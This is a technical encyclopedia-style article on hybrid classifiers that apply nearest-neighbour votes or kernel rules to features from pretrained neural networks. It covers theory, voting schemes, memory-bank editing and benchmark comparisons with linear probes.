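# Hybrid classifiers that apply nearest-neighbour or kernel decisions to learned features

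## Feature extractors, decision rules and the softmax output

A hybrid classifier takes its features from a neural network and makes its decision wholly or partly with a nearest-neighbour or kernel rule. In an ordinary neural classifier, most of the layers turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into a probability for each class. A hybrid keeps the earlier layers and replaces or supplements the last one. For example, it might find the labelled training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list and assign the most common label among them. The same design is used in image classification, in language models that predict the next word, and in systems that reuse a pretrained network for a new task.

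### The two halves of a neural classifier

The feature extractor is the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $z = f(x)$, called the feature vector or embedding. This vector usually comes from the penultimate layer and is long. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) compares image networks that produce between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per image.

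The decision rule is the step from the feature vector to a label or to class scores. In a standard network this is a linear head, which scores each class $c$ by a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c .$$

Training sets the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. The points where two classes have equal scores form a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. A linear head trained on an extractor whose weights are kept fixed is called a linear probe.

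The scores can be any real numbers. To get probabilities from them, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), works through the softmax calculation for a picture of a cat. The class scores are 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by the sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the raw scores already determine the label. In this example the label is wrong, and softmax assigns it 87% confidence.

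A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 87% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.87 are correct. A single confident mistake therefore does not prove that a classifier is bad, since even a calibrated one gets 13% of those answers wrong. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration, because it turns any scores into positive numbers that sum to one, including the scores for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

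### Deciding by neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) vote has no weights to train, but it needs a memory bank, a store of labelled feature vectors. To classify a new input, called the query, the rule computes its feature vector, measures the distance from it to every stored vector, picks the $k$ closest and returns the most common label among them.

"Closest" depends on a choice of distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind:

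$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2} .$$

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

If every vector has length one, the two distances always pick the same neighbours. Otherwise they may not.

In a small example, the extractor produces two features, the memory bank contains two examples of class A and two of class B, and the query's feature vector is (1, 0.9).

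| Stored vector | Label | Euclidean distance to query | Cosine distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| (3, 0.5) | A | 2.04 | 0.157 |
| (1, 1.1) | B | 0.20 | 0.0050 |
| (0.9, 1) | B | 0.14 | 0.0055 |

With $k = 3$ and Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbours are both B points and the nearer A point, so the rule assigns the query to B by two votes to one. Cosine distance swaps the order of the two B points but does not change the vote. With $k = 4$ the vote is tied, so the rule needs a tie-breaking convention. A linear head that labels all four stored points correctly can still assign this query to A.

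Training does not determine $k$ or the distance, so researchers have to choose them by trial, using data outside the memory bank. Within the bank, every stored example is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule looks perfect with $k = 1$. Li and colleagues tried different values of $k$ on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that about seven neighbours worked best. They stress that the best value varies a great deal between datasets.

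A plain vote counts the third neighbour in full and the fourth not at all. A kernel allows something more gradual. It is a function $\kappa(u,v)$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and behaves as an inner product, which means that some mapping $\varphi$ into a vector space satisfies $\kappa(u,v) = \varphi(u)\cdot\varphi(v)$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$\kappa(u,v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

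where the length $\ell$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. With $\ell = 1$, the query at (1, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.99 to the nearest B point and 0.12 to the farthest A point. A kernel classifier builds its class scores out of such similarities. A Gaussian process uses them to define a probability distribution over functions, and so gives its predictions with uncertainties attached.

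### What neighbours can achieve with unlimited data

The k-NN rule is old. Lecture notes from Ohio State trace it to Fix and Hodges in 1951, and statisticians have since worked out fairly completely what it can do when data are unlimited. Their yardstick is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. It is usually above zero, because inputs that look the same can carry different labels. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label 1. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label every time, and its error is

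$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(X),\, 1-\eta(X)\}\big].$$

Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that, for two classes, the error of the 1-NN rule tends to a limit of at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$ as the number of stored examples grows, where $R^*$ is the Bayes error. The limit is therefore at most twice the Bayes error. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is so close to the query $x$ that both labels have nearly the same probability $\eta(x)$ of being class 1. The rule errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$, and averaging over inputs gives the bound. Cover and Hart needed smoothness conditions on the data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gave two proofs without them, one of which was originally due to Charles Stone.

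An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that every input has label B with probability 0.9 and label A otherwise, regardless of its position. Always answering B is the best policy and errs 10% of the time. The 1-NN rule copies the label of one neighbour, which is itself A 10% of the time, so the rule errs 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A majority vote among three neighbours reduces the error to 12.2%. With a hundred neighbours, a majority for A is so rare that the error is almost exactly 10%. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same point by comparing 1 and 100 neighbours, and adds that even 100 does not guarantee the Bayes error. For any fixed $k$, there are problems on which the error stays above the Bayes error however large the training set is.

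The remedy is to let $k$ grow with the number of stored examples $n$, but more slowly. Stone proved in 1977 that if $k \to \infty$ and $k/n \to 0$, the error of the k-NN rule tends to the Bayes error whatever the distribution of the data, a property called universal consistency. The growing $k$ averages out the noise in individual labels, and the shrinking fraction $k/n$ keeps the neighbours close to the query. Setting $k$ to the square root of $n$ meets both conditions, giving a thousand neighbours for a million examples and ten thousand for a hundred million.

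Stone's theorem concerns Euclidean distance between vectors of a fixed length. For other distances, Pestov (2025), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, shows that k-NN is universally consistent in a complete separable metric space (a class that includes most spaces of practical interest) exactly when the space satisfies a condition on its Nagata dimension. The factor-of-two bound for 1-NN holds in exactly the same spaces. Pestov also shows that even the real line has a metric, uniformly equivalent to the usual one, under which k-NN is not universally consistent.

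These theorems guarantee less for a hybrid classifier than they seem to. They describe a limit, and how fast a vote on learned features approaches it depends on the extractor. The limit is also the Bayes error of the *feature vectors*, which can be higher than that of the original inputs but never lower, because an extractor can lose information about the label but can't add any. Rimanic and colleagues illustrate this loss with $f(x) = |x|$. If one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, the function folds one onto the other, and no decision rule can separate them afterwards.

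### Why not compare pixels?

Although an extractor can only lose information, comparing raw images instead works badly in practice, because pixel distance has little to do with what the pictures show. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a portrait and three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one with a colour tint. All three are at the same pixel distance from the original. A person sees the shifted copy as the same picture, but the shift changes pixel values all over the grid.

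Noise has a similar effect. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) reports that neighbour search on raw pixels often fails under even minor disturbances, and instead compares vectors from a network's penultimate layer. It uses this layer rather than earlier ones because earlier layers give much longer vectors, and closeness between those vectors is a less reliable sign that two images have the same meaning.

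Learned features can greatly reduce the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier. On CIFAR-10, Rimanic and colleagues measured an error of 64.6% for a k-NN vote on raw pixels and 8.5% for one on the features of EfficientNet-B4, a pretrained image network. They picked the best $k$ for each on the test images, which makes both errors look slightly lower than they should but can't account for a gap of 56 points. The network changes which images are near each other, so the gain doesn't come just from shorter vectors. When they compressed the 3,072 pixel values to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, the error was still 57.5%.

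Learned features do not always improve nearest-neighbour classification. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, raw pixels gave an error of 2.9%. Every pretrained network in the comparison did worse; the best had an error of 4.9%, and EfficientNet-B4, which did very well on CIFAR-10, misclassified 74.5% of the digits. Pixel distance is well suited to MNIST because the digits are similar in size and centred on a plain background, whereas a network trained on another task need not separate a 4 from a 9. Learned features help a nearest-neighbour vote when the extractor preserves the differences that the new labels depend on.

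### Why replace the softmax layer?

A linear head already works well on good features and takes little compute to run, so the case for a memory bank rests mainly on advantages other than accuracy and compute. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) found that a plain neighbour vote was somewhat less accurate than a linear probe on the same encoder, but they still recommend the memory bank because people can edit it.

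Adding a class to a linear head means training it again, whereas adding one to a memory bank only means inserting some labelled vectors. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes in this way to a bank that held the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. Without any further training, the system labelled about 87% of the images from the new classes correctly, and its accuracy on the original classes changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. Deleting an entry is just as simple and removes its vote, but if the extractor was trained on the deleted image, the image's influence remains in the extractor's weights.

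A neighbour vote can also be traced to specific stored examples. The query at (1, 0.9) gets label B because of the stored examples at (0.9, 1) and (1, 1.1), so anyone who doubts the answer can inspect those two and check their labels. The examples explain the vote but not why the extractor placed the three inputs close together, which may be harder to understand for a real image.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that softmax probabilities are an unreliable measure of confidence for inputs unlike the training data. Their main evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Networks often assign more probability to the wrong class on the altered input than they assigned to the right class on the original. Papernot and McDaniel also point out that a fifty-fifty softmax output can occur either because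 the input is ambiguous or because the network saw nothing like it in training.

Distances can help distinguish ambiguous inputs from strange ones, since an ambiguous input has close neighbours with mixed labels and a strange one may have no close neighbours at all. In the four-point example, a query at (100, 90) lies about 132 units from the nearest stored point, which suggests that it is strange. The vote still returns a label, so someone has to check the distance separately. The choice of distance also matters. The vector (100, 90) points in the same direction as (1, 0.9), so its cosine distances to the stored points are exactly those in the table and don't show that it is unusual. Cosine distance can be more informative with real encoders. Geirhos and colleagues used it and found that images from their 64 new classes did lie farther from the ImageNet examples. But no distance helps if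 the extractor maps a strange input right next to familiar ones.

### A short history

The idea of running a neighbour search on a network's internal features is older than deep learning. Papernot and McDaniel credit it to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who proposed in 1999 to explain a small network's prediction by finding the training cases with the most similar internal representations. The network still made the decision. Learned features came into wide use once large convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture) were publicly available. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took the features of one such network, OverFeat, and beat highly tuned specialist systems on a range of visual classification tasks it had not been trained for. The usual decision rule on such features at the time was a support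 vector machine, a classifier that places the border between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Papernot and McDaniel brought neighbours back into the decision itself in 2018, with a search at every layer of the network, and other researchers soon applied neighbour votes to language models. Today the neighbour vote is also routinely used to evaluate features. The standard ImageNet test for DINO, a family of image encoders that learn without labels, includes a k-NN vote with cosine similarity on the frozen features. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) follows that protocol and reports the best result among five values of $k$ from 5 to 100.

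## Nearest-neighbour votes on a fixed feature extractor

The simplest hybrid classifier runs a nearest-neighbour vote on feature vectors from a pretrained network with fixed weights. It needs no training for the new task, but someone still has to choose the encoder (the usual name for a pretrained feature extractor), which of its features to use, how to scale them, how many neighbours to count and how to weight each vote. The effect of these choices on accuracy ranges from a tenth of a percentage point to more than fifteen points.

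### Building the memory bank

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute one vector, or token, for each patch. Many also have an extra token, called CLS, that summarizes the whole image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced DINO, used the CLS token from the last layer as the feature vector, which has 384 numbers in the small model and 768 in the base model.

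The main alternative to the CLS token is the average of the patch tokens, and the better choice depends on the encoder. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, tested both on UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes. With a version of DINOv3 (a recent DINO encoder) trained on satellite images, k-NN accuracy was 43.2% on CLS tokens and 60.5% on averaged patch tokens. With the version trained on web images, averaging raised accuracy only from 84.9% to 85.9%.

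Stored images and queries must be preprocessed in the same way. A common method is to resize the shorter side to 256 pixels, crop the central 224 by 224 square, and rescale the colour values as in the encoder's training.

The feature vectors usually need scaling too. Dividing each vector by its length turns cosine similarity into a dot product. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, also subtract the average vector of the bank. This helps if all the vectors share a large common component, which would otherwise make their cosine similarities all close to 1. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, also rescale every feature to the same spread across the training images, so that a feature with large values can't dominate the distance.

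The bank is a matrix with one row per labelled image, plus a list of the labels. It doesn't need the images themselves. For ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues multiply this matrix by the query's vector, which gives the query's similarity to all 1.28 million labelled images in one operation, and keep the $k$ largest values. For much larger banks, they use approximate search.

### Four ways to count the votes

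The search returns $k$ neighbours in order of distance, $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_k$, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$. A voting rule gives neighbour $i$ a weight $w_i$ and picks the class with the largest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the neighbour has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Geirhos and colleagues compare four choices of weight, where $d_i$ is the cosine distance:

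| Rule | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|
| Plurality | $1$ |
| Distance | $e^{-d_i}$ |
| Softmax | $e^{-d_i/\tau}$, with $\tau = 0.07$ |
| Rank | $1/(\alpha + i)$, with $\alpha = 2$ |

Softmax voting applies the same function as an ordinary network's last layer, but to similarities rather than class scores. The temperature $\tau$ controls how fast a vote loses weight with distance. Many papers write the weight as $e^{s_i/\tau}$, where $s_i = 1 - d_i$ is the cosine similarity. This equals $e^{-d_i/\tau}$ times a constant, so both forms pick the same winner. Rank voting, proposed by Geirhos and colleagues, uses only the order of the neighbours, not their distances.

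Suppose that a query's three nearest neighbours have label A and lie at a cosine distance of 0.1, and that the next six have label B and lie at 0.3. With $k = 3$ every rule answers A. With $k = 9$ the rules disagree:

| Rule | Share of the total weight for A | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 33% | B |
| Distance | 38% | B |
| Softmax | 90% | A |
| Rank | 52% | A |

Distance voting is almost the same as plurality voting here. A neighbour at 0.1 counts only 1.2 times as much as one at 0.3, because $e^{-d}$ hardly changes over so short a range. Dividing the distances by 0.07 first raises the ratio to about 17. A wins narrowly under rank voting, and a tenth neighbour with label B would change the result to B. Under softmax voting, A would win until there were 53 B neighbours at 0.3.

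### Why more neighbours can lower accuracy

One might expect a vote to improve with more neighbours, since each adds information. Geirhos and colleagues found otherwise when they ran the four rules on ImageNet with features from DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 300 million parameters:

| Rule | $k=10$ | $k=50$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 83.2% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| Distance | 83.3% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
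| Softmax | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Rank | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% |

Copying the single nearest neighbour's label gives 81.1% accuracy, so a plurality vote among a hundred neighbours does only slightly better. The hundredth neighbour has the right label far more often than chance, but less often than the first. If distant neighbours count nearly as much as close ones, they can outvote the few that most resemble the query, because there are more of them. The right label usually appears among the hundred neighbours' labels, as it does for about 98% of images with the best encoder that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

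Small classes make the problem worse. In the UC Merced experiment, Agrawal and colleagues stored ten images per class and used $k = 20$, so at least ten of the twenty neighbours had to come from the wrong classes. Uneven class sizes cause similar trouble. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) notes that even with $\tau = 0.07$, a stored vector next to the query counts only six or seven times as much as one 30 degrees away. If $k$ is large, the largest classes can therefore win the vote because they have more stored vectors.

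Rank voting reduces the damage but doesn't always remove it. Geirhos and colleagues describe its accuracy as rising with $k$ and then levelling off. Their results for CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained to match images with captions, fit this description, with accuracy staying at 79.7% from 30 neighbours to 100. With DINOv2 ViT-L/14, however, accuracy falls from 83.6% to 83.3%. At its best $k$, rank voting ties with softmax voting on DINOv2 and beats it by only 0.3 points on CLIP, so its main benefit is that a poor choice of $k$ lowers accuracy less.

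The best $k$ for a plain vote seems fairly stable across encoders. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, ran plurality votes on ImageNet with six encoders and found that all six did best with between 7 and 11 neighbours. With SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and captions, accuracy was 83.7% for one neighbour, 86.6% for nine and 85.4% for 51.

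### How the vote compares with a linear probe on DINOv2

Geirhos and colleagues report that a k-NN vote on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 features reaches 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as the standard test set. A linear probe on the same encoder reaches 86.3%, so the k-NN vote makes about 1,400 more mistakes.

Replacing the plain vote with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that takes both images and text, gave 88.5% accuracy, which is higher than the probe's. Gemini was given the query image and its 50 nearest neighbours, with their labels, and asked for the query's label. Without the neighbours it was right 69.6% of the time, so they added 18.9 points. However, this method uses a second large network to make the decision, and that network can look at the query itself. The result suggests that the retrieved examples contain more information than any of the four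 voting rules extracts.

The comparison changes on images that differ from ImageNet's training photographs. The table below has one column for a bank of ImageNet's training images and another for a bank of a far larger collection. The probe's accuracies come from the original DINOv2 paper.

| Test set | Linear probe | Vote, ImageNet bank | Vote, larger bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong) | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
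| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of similar photographs) | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |

With the ImageNet bank, the vote does 12.5 points worse on ImageNet-A but 2.2 points better on Sketch, so a memory bank's robustness depends on how the images change.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that doubtful labels in ImageNet-A explain some of the errors. They show misclassified pictures whose neighbours look sensible, such as one labelled as a teddy bear that the vote classified as a type of fence. The labels may well be poor, but the linear probe does much better on the same labels, so they probably don't account for most of the gap. Even with Gemini, the ImageNet bank reaches only 68.4% on this set.

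The larger bank does better on all four sets, but not purely because it has more images. Geirhos and colleagues took the extra images from JFT, a Google collection of about three billion images, ignored the original labels and had a classifier with 22 billion parameters assign new ones. The bank's labels therefore contain some of what that classifier had learned.

### Adding, deleting and down-weighting examples

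The 64 classes that Geirhos and colleagues added to their bank came from NINCO, a dataset that excludes anything belonging to an ImageNet class. Copying the nearest neighbour's label was right for 86.4% of the images from these classes, and the four voting rules scored between 86.9% and 87.5%, so the choice of rule mattered little. The encoder placed images of the same class close together, although no one had trained it to recognise these classes.

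In a second experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested how many examples a new class needs. They used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, and treated one species at a time as newly discovered. The bank held 50 images of every other species and between zero and 50 of the new one. They classified each query with a rule that descends the taxonomic tree, rather than with a vote. At each level, the rule picks the branch whose examples lie about as far from the query as from one another. With no images of the new species in the bank, it still found the right genus 35.2% of the time. Five to ten images were enough to substantially improve species-level accuracy.

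Deleting an example from the bank removes its vote but not what the encoder learned from it. Training adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ in many small steps, each computed from training images, so the final weights depend on all of those images together. Deleting a stored pair $(z_i, y_i)$ leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so the query's vector $f_\theta(x)$, the other stored vectors and the distances between them also stay the same. If the encoder learned from someone's photographs to tell their face from others, it can still do so after all those photographs are deleted from the bank.

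Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend training the encoder on public data that nobody will need to withdraw, while keeping private data only in the bank. Deletion then works as intended if no other part of the system has used the deleted example. The reliability scores described next do use such examples, so the operator would have to recompute them after a deletion.

A milder edit is to keep a bad example but give it less weight. Such examples are common in ImageNet, where around 20% of labels have some kind of problem, according to Volkov and colleagues. The class "ram, tup" contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorns, although bighorns have their own class. A bighorn query can therefore have a neighbour that looks just like it but is wrongly labelled "ram, tup".

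To find harmful examples, Geirhos and colleagues classified every ImageNet training image using the rest of the bank, with 100 neighbours each. They counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong decision, and call this number $\nu$. In hard pruning, they deleted the 26,257 images with a count of at least 128, about 2% of the bank. In soft pruning, they kept every image but multiplied its vote by

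$$\gamma = \frac{1.75}{1 + \nu}$$

if it had contributed to at least one error. One error reduces a vote to 88% of its normal weight, ten errors to 16% and a hundred to 2%.

Hard pruning raised the accuracy of rank voting from 83.6% to 83.7%, and soft pruning raised it to 84.1%. Geirhos and colleagues tried every $k$ from 1 to 100 and kept the best result on the validation images, so all three figures are slightly too high. They did this for both the pruned and unpruned banks, so the half-point gain is more reliable than the accuracies themselves. The best result is 2.2 points below the linear probe.

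### Votes and linear probes on other encoders

The linear probe is usually more accurate on other encoders too. *DINOv3* (2025) uses linear probes for its main classification tests and reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet for its largest model, which has seven billion parameters. The exceptions come from 2021, when Jia and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet with eleven encoders. The vote was more accurate on two of them, both vision transformers trained on labelled images. On the smaller one, ViT-B/16, the vote scored 77.3% and the linear head 75.7%. Training with labels doesn't guarantee this result, since the vote scored more than three points lower than the linear head on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network also trained with labels.

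Two studies from 2026 made the comparison using more recent encoders on satellite and aerial images. Agrawal and colleagues tested 14 encoders on five datasets. They used 10% of each dataset for the bank and for training the probe, repeated the experiment over six random splits, and fixed $k$ at 20 in advance. The probe outperformed the nearest-neighbour vote in all 70 combinations of encoder and dataset.

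In *Less Is More*, Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026) trained their own encoders on large satellite archives and averaged the results over five classification tasks. They chose $k$, the distance and the type of feature vector on validation images, and measured accuracy on separate test images. This tests the vote more fairly than a fixed $k$ would, without inflating its accuracy by tuning on the test data. The table gives their results for encoders trained on full archives, next to averages over the five datasets of Agrawal and colleagues.

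| Study | Encoder's training method | k-NN vote | Linear probe | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | DINOv3 | 89.0% | 94.6% | 5.5 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Masked autoencoder | 66.8% | 89.7% | 22.9 |
| Astruc and colleagues | DINOv2 | 57.3% | 63.8% | 6.5 |
| Astruc and colleagues | LeJEPA | 55.6% | 63.3% | 7.7 |
| Astruc and colleagues | Masked autoencoder | 61.9% | 69.0% | 7.1 |

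Astruc and colleagues average scores over five tasks. One task allows several labels per image, and its score is F1, which penalises both missed and false labels, rather than accuracy.

The 22.9-point gap was measured on a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the hidden patches of an image. This task doesn't directly encourage it to place images of the same class close together. Information about the class may lie in a few directions of the feature space, among many that record position, texture or lighting. A linear probe can learn to weight the useful directions, whereas a distance counts them all. When Agrawal and colleagues moved from the base MAE model to the large one, the probe's accuracy rose and the vote's fell on every dataset.

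*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a test without any linear probe. The task was to identify the correct statue among 306 dwarf statues by searching for the nearest image. DINOv3 ranked the correct statue first for 94.4% of queries, DINOv2 for 93.1% and MAE for only 46.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues' setup somewhat exaggerates the gap, because $k = 20$ is a poor choice for UC Merced with ten stored images per class. Without that dataset, the average gap falls to just over 4 points for DINOv3 and about 19 for MAE. Astruc and colleagues' MAE shows a much smaller gap, but they trained it on satellite images, averaged or max-pooled its patch tokens and tuned $k$. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

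A k-NN vote and a linear probe can also rank encoders differently. Fuller and colleagues trained an MAE to swap CLS tokens between two altered versions of the same image. After 800 passes through the training data, one variant of their method beat their MAE by 4.2 points in a k-NN vote on ImageNet but lost to it with a linear probe, by 63.9% to 65.0%. A high probe score is therefore not enough reason to choose an encoder for a memory bank without also testing it with a vote. Agrawal and colleagues found a substitute for the vote that takes little compute, the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each image lies to its own class than to the nearest other class. On four of their five datasets, it ranked the 14 encoders almost exactly as k-NN accuracy did.

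Published k-NN accuracies are hard to compare because the procedures vary. The original DINO paper used an untuned temperature of 0.07 and found that 20 neighbours consistently worked best. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses 200 neighbours and a temperature of 0.1, and *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports the better of its results with 10 and 20 neighbours. Fuller and colleagues searched a grid of at least 144 combinations of $k$ and temperature on the evaluation images and reported the result for the better of two feature vectors.

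Tuning $k$ on the test images makes the vote look more accurate than it would be in use, but the effect can be tiny on a large test set. Volkov and colleagues measured it for SigLIP 2, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the test set. Their best accuracy was 86.61% when they picked $k$ on those images and 86.55% when they picked it by cross-validation on the training images, which means repeatedly holding out some of them. They tried only eight values of $k$. A wider search on a few hundred test images could inflate the result much more.

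## Kernel classifiers and features trained for them

A kernel classifier compares the query with all the stored examples, or with a subset chosen during training, instead of only the nearest few. It can use a fixed extractor, as the votes in the previous section did. Training can also adjust the extractor so that distances between its feature vectors predict the label better.

### Three kernel rules for fixed features

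The simplest kernel rule is a weighted average of the stored labels, which Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964 for predicting numbers. For a query with feature vector $z$ and stored vectors $z_i$ with labels $y_i$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\,\kappa(z, z_i)}{\sum_i \kappa(z, z_i)} .$$

This rule needs no fitting beyond the choice of kernel, but it requires storing every feature vector and label. In the four-point example from the first section, the kernel $\kappa(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ gives B about 84% of the weight and A about 16%.

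Softmax voting is almost the same rule. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance $d$, so a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$ equals the softmax weight $e^{-d/\tau}$ with $\tau = \ell^2$. The only difference is that softmax voting counts just the $k$ nearest neighbours.

Kernel ridge regression also adds up similarities, but it learns a coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each stored example:

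$$s(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(z, z_i), \qquad (K + \lambda I)\,\alpha = t .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of stored examples. The vector $t$ holds the targets, $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the constant $\lambda > 0$ keeps the coefficients small. With more than two classes, each class gets its own targets and coefficients, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The same formula gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian process.

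The table applies both rules to the four-point example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and B as the positive class.

| Stored vector | Label | Similarity to query | Share in the kernel average | Ridge coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 0.364 | 15.7% | −1.17 |
| (3, 0.5) | A | 0.016 | 0.7% | −0.62 |
| (1, 1.1) | B | 0.961 | 41.4% | 1.00 |
| (0.9, 1) | B | 0.980 | 42.2% | 0.34 |

The ridge score is 0.86, so this rule also predicts B. The two B points are almost duplicates. The kernel average counts both nearly in full, but ridge regression accounts for the similarity between stored examples, so the two B coefficients add up to only 1.34.

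The matrix $K$ makes the rule hard to fit on large datasets. Solving the system takes time proportional to the cube of the number of stored examples, and for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, $K$ alone would fill about 6.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. One solution is to fit the rule on a sample. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, used at most 10,000 random examples, and found that raising the limit to 100,000 on their largest dataset didn't change the results.

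A support vector machine has a similar prediction formula but usually stores less. For two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it answers with the sign of

$$s(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, \kappa(z, z_i) + b, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0 .$$

Training looks for the border with the widest gap (the margin) to the nearest examples, while penalizing examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Examples on the correct side and outside the margin get $\alpha_i = 0$ and can be deleted, which leaves only the support vectors. Problems with more than two classes are usually handled by combining several two-class machines.

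In the four-point example with the plain inner product as kernel, the support vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 1.1). The border runs halfway between them, and the query falls on B's side. Deleting the other two points wouldn't move the border. After training, the support vectors aren't needed either, because with this kernel the sum reduces to a single weight vector, as in a linear head. With a Gaussian kernel the sum can't be reduced this way, so the machine must keep its support vectors, and there can be many of them if the classes overlap.

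### How much a non-linear rule adds

Unlike a linear head, a Gaussian kernel can draw curved borders between classes. Mohammadigohari and Mücke (2026), in *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations*, measured how much this helps on the 512 features of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They fitted every rule by ridge regression on the same labelled images, with five random splits. Besides the Gaussian kernel they tried a Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with the distance rather than with its square, and the Brownian kernel

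$$\kappa(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert u\rVert + \lVert v\rVert - \lVert u-v\rVert\big),$$

which has no width to tune. One version of the Brownian kernel uses Euclidean length, and the other adds up a separate kernel for each feature. With 1,000 labelled images, the accuracies were as follows. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and EuroSAT of satellite images.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT |
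|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 79.6% | 45.4% | 90.6% |
| Gaussian | 80.5% | 46.6% | 91.5% |
| Laplace | 80.7% | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Brownian, feature by feature | 79.7% | 45.7% | 90.6% |
| Brownian, Euclidean | 80.7% | 47.3% | 91.9% |

The Euclidean Brownian kernel beat the linear rule by 0.65 to 1.90 percentage points in all six comparisons (three datasets, each with 500 and with 1,000 labels). The feature-by-feature version hardly improved on the linear rule. It can fit a nonlinear response to each feature but can't represent interactions between features, so the Euclidean kernel's gain probably comes from those interactions.

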